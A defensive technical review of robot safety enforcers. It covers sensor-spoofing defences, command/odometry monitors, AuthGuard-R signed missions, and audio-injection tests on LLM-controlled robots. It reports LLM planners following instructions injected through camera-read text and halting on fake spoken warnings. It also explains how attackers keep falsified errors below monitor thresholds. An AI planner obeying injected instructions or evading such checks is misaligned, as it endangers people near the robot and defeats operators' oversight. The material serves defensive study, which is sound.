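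Even when the estimation error is bounded, a threshold high enough to prevent all false alarms usually lets an attack push the error beyond its normal range. The designer can lower the threshold and accept false alarms, widen the safety margin and accept slower driving, or make the estimator rely less on its sensors. The last option reduces the effect of false readings, but an estimator that ignored its sensors entirely would be useless.

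An attacker who only wants to disrupt a fleet's work may need even smaller errors. According to *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), an attacker who knows about the monitor can keep falsified positions close to normal and still influence which robot gets which task.

### Cross-checking several sensors

If a robot has three independent distance sensors and an attacker can falsify only one, the enforcer can identify the false reading because the other two agree. With only two sensors, it can't tell which reading is false, but it can act on the shorter distance.

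*Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends both ideas to a robot's full state. It assumes an attacker who knows everything about the system and can send any false signal, but can falsify at most s sensors. If the robot's state can always be calculated after removing any 2s sensors, the filter can identify the true state. If the state can always be calculated after removing s sensors, but not always after removing 2s, the filter gets a short list of possible states and looks for a command that is safe in all of them. The team proved that this keeps the robot safe as long as such a command exists, and tried it on a simulated vehicle with five measurements.

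There may be no command that is safe in every possible state. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) note in *Secure Safety Filter* that some attacks leave a robot at risk whatever it does. They tested their filter on a physical drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence and had duplicate readings of its horizontal position and speed. When the filter found no safe command, it commanded zero velocity. In the test, a sensor attack drove the drone out of the permitted area without the filter, but the drone stayed inside with it.

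Two sensors count as independent only if the same attack can't affect both. Two lidars of the same model would probably respond to the same laser, and two sensors on one cable may both be vulnerable to anyone who can send messages on it. Combining sensors that work on different principles is better.

Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) tested a defence of this kind in *D-SLAMSpoof*. Their attacker places a single laser device beside the route and knows the route and the lidar's specifications, but has no access to the robot's software. Earlier attacks mostly worked in places with few distinctive features, but this one also shifted the position estimate in feature-rich places, in simulations and in the real world.

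The defence compares the lidar-based position with motion measured by the wheels and inertial sensors, which the laser doesn't affect. If the two disagree, the robot ignores the lidar position and uses *dead reckoning*, which tracks position from the robot's own motion alone. After the attack, it restarts lidar localisation. Nagata and colleagues report over 90% detection accuracy.

Dead reckoning drifts, so this defense suits an attack that ends once the robot has passed the device. It also protects only the position estimate. If an attacker hides a pallet from the lidar without shifting the robot's apparent position, the comparison does not detect the attack.

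### Comparing commands with measured motion

runtime_integrity, a ROS 2 monitoring package released in May 2026, replaced the guard against late commands. According to *[Release] runtime_integrity v0.3-alpha*, it compares the commands on /cmd_vel with the robot's odometry over short periods and reports mismatches through ROS's standard diagnostics.

The package distinguishes between wheel slip, sudden jumps in the position estimate, and timing problems. In the published sample outputs, a slipping wheel gave a mismatch score of 1.73 and a position jump gave 50.8. If the localisation software spreads a jump over several updates, the package may report a general mismatch or a timing problem instead. A slow, deliberate shift in the position estimate would be even harder to identify.

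The package's ability to detect problems depends on the source of its odometry. If the odometry comes only from the wheels, a wheel spinning on an oily floor registers as forward motion. *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, a post about the package's predecessor, recommends odometry that combines several sensors, which should reduce false alarms. But if one of those sensors is a lidar under attack, the comparison relies on the falsified data.

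A threshold on short-term mismatch between commanded and measured motion, like one on single sensor readings, misses small errors that add up. If the monitor ignores mismatches below 4 centimetres per second, the robot can end up 1.2 metres from where its commands should have taken it after 30 seconds. Checking the position against a fixed reference, such as a marker on the floor, limits how long such an error can build up. If a hostile source orders the robot into a wall at 0.5 metres per second, there is no mismatch until the robot hits the wall, because it is moving as commanded.

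The most detailed test of this approach on a physical ground robot is still *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which used a small two-wheeled Khepera robot with wheel encoders, a lidar and an indoor positioning system. The detector predicts the robot's motion from its commands. It then tests several hypotheses, each assuming that a different sensor is reliable, and selects the one that best fits the data. This can work even when two of the three sensors give false readings, whereas a majority vote would accept those readings if they agreed.

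The team ran 11 attack scenarios and 9 clean runs on a course with three box-shaped obstacles. The attacks included a blocked lidar, a jammed wheel and a 7-centimetre shift in the reported position. The detector identified every attack, with average false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.86% and 0.97% per check. Detection took an average of 0.35 seconds for sensor attacks and 0.61 seconds for wheel attacks.

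The results are good, but the robot moved at only about 5 centimetres per second. In 0.35 seconds it covered less than 2 centimetres, while a cart at 1 metre per second would cover 35. Attackers could also avoid detection by keeping position shifts below 2 centimetres or speed changes below 0.006 metres per second. Guo and colleagues regard such changes as insignificant because the robot's controller keeps correcting its path. But the speed threshold is about 13% of the test robot's speed, and a speed change of a similar percentage would matter on a faster robot.

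The design also puts the detector inside the planner and assumes the planner is trustworthy. If the planner may be compromised, the detector has to move to the enforcer's side and use the commands the enforcer passed on, not those the planner reports sending.

### Permitted motion that serves the attacker

Even with correct measurements, an enforcer cannot detect misuse if the robot's movement breaks no rule. A hijacked delivery robot can take a parcel to the wrong room, or photograph a private office while standing still. Keep-out areas prevent some of this, but they usually apply to every job, while the right room and parcel change with each job. RoboGuard's constraints likewise concern safety, not who approved the task.

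AuthGuard-R, which Chepuri and Srivastava published in September 2026, handles this with signed missions. A person's request becomes a structured record of the permitted robot, actions, objects, places, numerical limits and expiry time. The person confirms the record and signs it with a cryptographic key. For each action that the planner proposes, a fixed program then checks that:

- the signature is valid and the mission hasn't expired, been revoked or already been completed;
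- the mission names this robot;
- the action, object, place and numerical values are all within the mission;
- any extra approvals, such as a supervisor's signature for a restricted area, are present.

The robot acts only if AuthGuard-R and a separate safety gate both accept the action. AuthGuard-R also labels each piece of information with its source. Text that the camera reads can inform the planner, but it can't change the destination. If Room 101 really is closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

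Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions by hand, such as going to the wrong place, taking the wrong object or reusing an old mission. They designed the actions to satisfy the safety gate, so the gate alone was bound to pass all eleven. This result illustrates the gap but doesn't measure how often it occurs. With AuthGuard-R added, the system rejected all eleven and still accepted seven legitimate actions. The paper's breakdown by category adds up to only ten unauthorised actions.

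Two language models then received a signed task along with an injected instruction to change it, for example in text read by a camera. Some injected instructions came from fixed templates, and another model wrote the rest, revising them after each response.

| Planner | Injected instructions | Trials in which the planner followed the change | Rejected by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
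| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 |

The planners' behaviour varied widely, but the check rejected every unauthorised action, which is roughly what a deterministic check should do. The 109 cases have limited variety because they come from only six kinds of change, repeated ten times in each experiment. Neither planner followed an instruction to use a tool or sensor outside the mission, such as starting a video recording, so the only evidence that AuthGuard-R would stop a robot from filming in a private room is one hand-written case.

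These tests used no robot or simulator. The program checked proposed actions as data, so the tests don't show what happens when the program rejects the next action of a robot halfway down a corridor. Chepuri and Srivastava leave a full ROS 2 test to future work.

A signed mission can also be too broad. If the operator authorises delivery to any room on the second floor, a malicious sign can direct the robot to any of those rooms and AuthGuard-R will approve it. The instruction "inspect the room" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the robot may record, store or transmit images. Chepuri and Srivastava want the system to resolve such questions before anyone signs the mission. In one of their early tests, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission omitted that condition, so AuthGuard-R accepted an unwarranted return. It rejected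 the same action once they had added the condition.

False measurements can defeat this check as well. If the position estimate puts the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, AuthGuard-R can approve a delivery to the wrong room. The 6-metre error in *MirrorDrift* would be more than enough to put the estimate in a neighbouring office.

### Forcing a robot to stop

An attacker may only want to stop the robot from working. A hijacked planner can do this without triggering the enforcer by sending zero velocity or nothing at all. It can also send an endless series of unsafe commands, each of which the enforcer correctly blocks. In either case, the robot needs another command source to start moving again.

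Someone who doesn't control the command source can still create false obstacles or false alarms. Steps that make an enforcer harder to deceive often make these attacks easier. If the robot obeys whichever of two sensors reports the shorter distance, an attacker who falsifies either one can stop it. Sensitive detectors can also cause needless stops. At 20 checks a second, the 0.86% false-positive rate in Guo and colleagues' test would produce a false alarm about every six seconds. The rate would probably be lower in ordinary driving, since many of the errors occurred as an attack began or ended. A robot that stopped at every alarm would still be of little use, so slowing down until several checks agree seems better.

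An attacker can also exploit the enforcer's limitations. *Not an Accident* evaluated humanoid filters and found cases for each one in which adding a single goal turned a successful task into a collision or a deadlock.

Robots that listen to speech are open to a simpler attack. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) inserted short false warnings into the audio transcript of a simulated household robot. An attacker could do this with a hidden loudspeaker or by compromising the online speech-to-text service used by a whole fleet. They tested four models with seven sets of instructions, six of which were meant to resist the attack. The table shows results for the five most effective warnings, under the standard instructions and under instructions to treat all audio as unreliable. Disruption includes stopping, calling a person unnecessarily and pausing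 to acknowledge the warning.

| Model | Stopped, standard instructions | Stopped, audio treated as unreliable | Any disruption, audio treated as unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

Qwen3-VL mostly no longer halted, but it kept acknowledging the warnings instead of continuing its task. The attack accounts for only 31.5 percentage points of its 98% stall rate, because the model often stalled under the same instructions without any false warning.

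A more serious problem is that, under the instruction to distrust audio, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Better instructions are unlikely to solve this because a text transcript contains nothing that distinguishes a colleague's shout from a recording. Several different warnings were also more effective than the same one repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent confirmation.

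The tests used generated images and single decisions, with no physical robot, and newer models may do better. Steinberg and Gal still seem right to recommend that emergency stops not depend on a language model's judgement of whether a voice is genuine. A robot can receive stop commands from a button on its own wire, or from a separate program that verifies the speaker before the transcript reaches the model.

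No design can rule out forced stops, because anyone nearby should be able to press the emergency stop, and anyone can stand in front of the robot. But a designer can make it harder to stop a whole fleet remotely, which is the more damaging attack.

### When a stopped robot is a hazard

Some robots have no safe way to stop, and others may stop in a bad place, such as a lift doorway or a road crossing. Delay can also cause harm, even if the robot doesn't move. In one of Chepuri and Srivastava's examples, a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a nurses' station by 14:30.

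According to *Detecting execution collapse before hard E-stop*, repeated stops also lead to unstable loads, wear on wheels, gears and brakes, interrupted production and staff time spent recovering the robot. False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. An attacker who triggers enough false alarms might get the operator to switch off the enforcer, even without access to it.

One answer is to give the robot safe places to wait and a trusted controller that can take it there. If waiting bays are 20 metres apart along a corridor, the nearest is never more than 10 metres away, or about 33 seconds at 0.3 metres per second. Whether the robot should make that trip depends on why it stopped. If the planner is sending unsafe commands but the sensors agree, a short, slow drive is reasonable. If the sensors disagree, the robot might have to rely on dead reckoning. With 2% drift, it would be 20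 centimetres off after 10 metres, which is acceptable in a wide corridor but not beside a staircase.

AuthGuard-R's design includes a small set of pre-approved emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Each is allowed only under narrow conditions, because an attacker could otherwise fake emergencies to send the robot back to base repeatedly. For ordinary actions, AuthGuard-R rejects the request whenever a signature, a piece of data or the check itself fails. Chepuri and Srivastava warn specifically against letting a robot carry out the planner's unchecked action when the authorisation program has crashed.

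### What intervention logs can reveal

A useful log records each requested command, the command the enforcer sent on, the rule that changed it, and the sensor readings at the time. One intervention is rarely enough to identify a cause, but patterns across several can narrow it down.

| Pattern in the log | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| One source keeps requesting forbidden speeds | A faulty or compromised planner, or a unit error |
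| Several robots stop at the same spot | A reflective surface, or a device placed beside the route |
| One sensor reports obstacles that the others don't | Dirt, damage or false signals |
| Commands and motion disagree, with no intervention | Wheel slip, a worn drive or a bypass |
| No interventions, but no progress towards the goal | A planner that is waiting, looping or deliberately stalling |

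The last pattern is easy to miss because it leaves the intervention log empty. Recording the remaining distance to the goal makes it visible, and would also help detect the acknowledgement loops that Steinberg and Gal found.

A tool in runtime_integrity can replay a robot's recordings and export the time, likely cause and size of each mismatch between command and motion to a spreadsheet file. Another post by the developer, *runtime_integrity*, presents these records as evidence for later review, not as a replacement for safety-rated controllers, scanners or emergency stops.

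Logs have the same gaps as the enforcer. If a false lidar reading hides a wall, the log records a clear path and a permitted speed until the collision. Keeping the raw data from every sensor may let investigators find the contradiction afterwards. A trip to the wrong room also looks normal unless the log includes the authorised mission.

AuthGuard-R records a reason for each rejection, such as an expired mission or an object outside its scope. These reasons help staff but could also help an attacker refine the next attempt, so a robot can log the details and send the planner a shorter answer. The shorter answer makes it harder for an uncompromised planner to correct its mistakes, as experience with ROSClaw suggests.

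An attacker may also try to edit the log. AuthGuard-R links its entries with cryptographic hashes, so changing one entry alters every later hash. Someone who controls the storage could still delete the whole log or write a new one, so the system regularly signs the latest hash or sends it to a separate service. Entries recorded since the last time it did so can still be removed undetected, and Chepuri and Srivastava suggest signing or sending the hash after every high-risk action.
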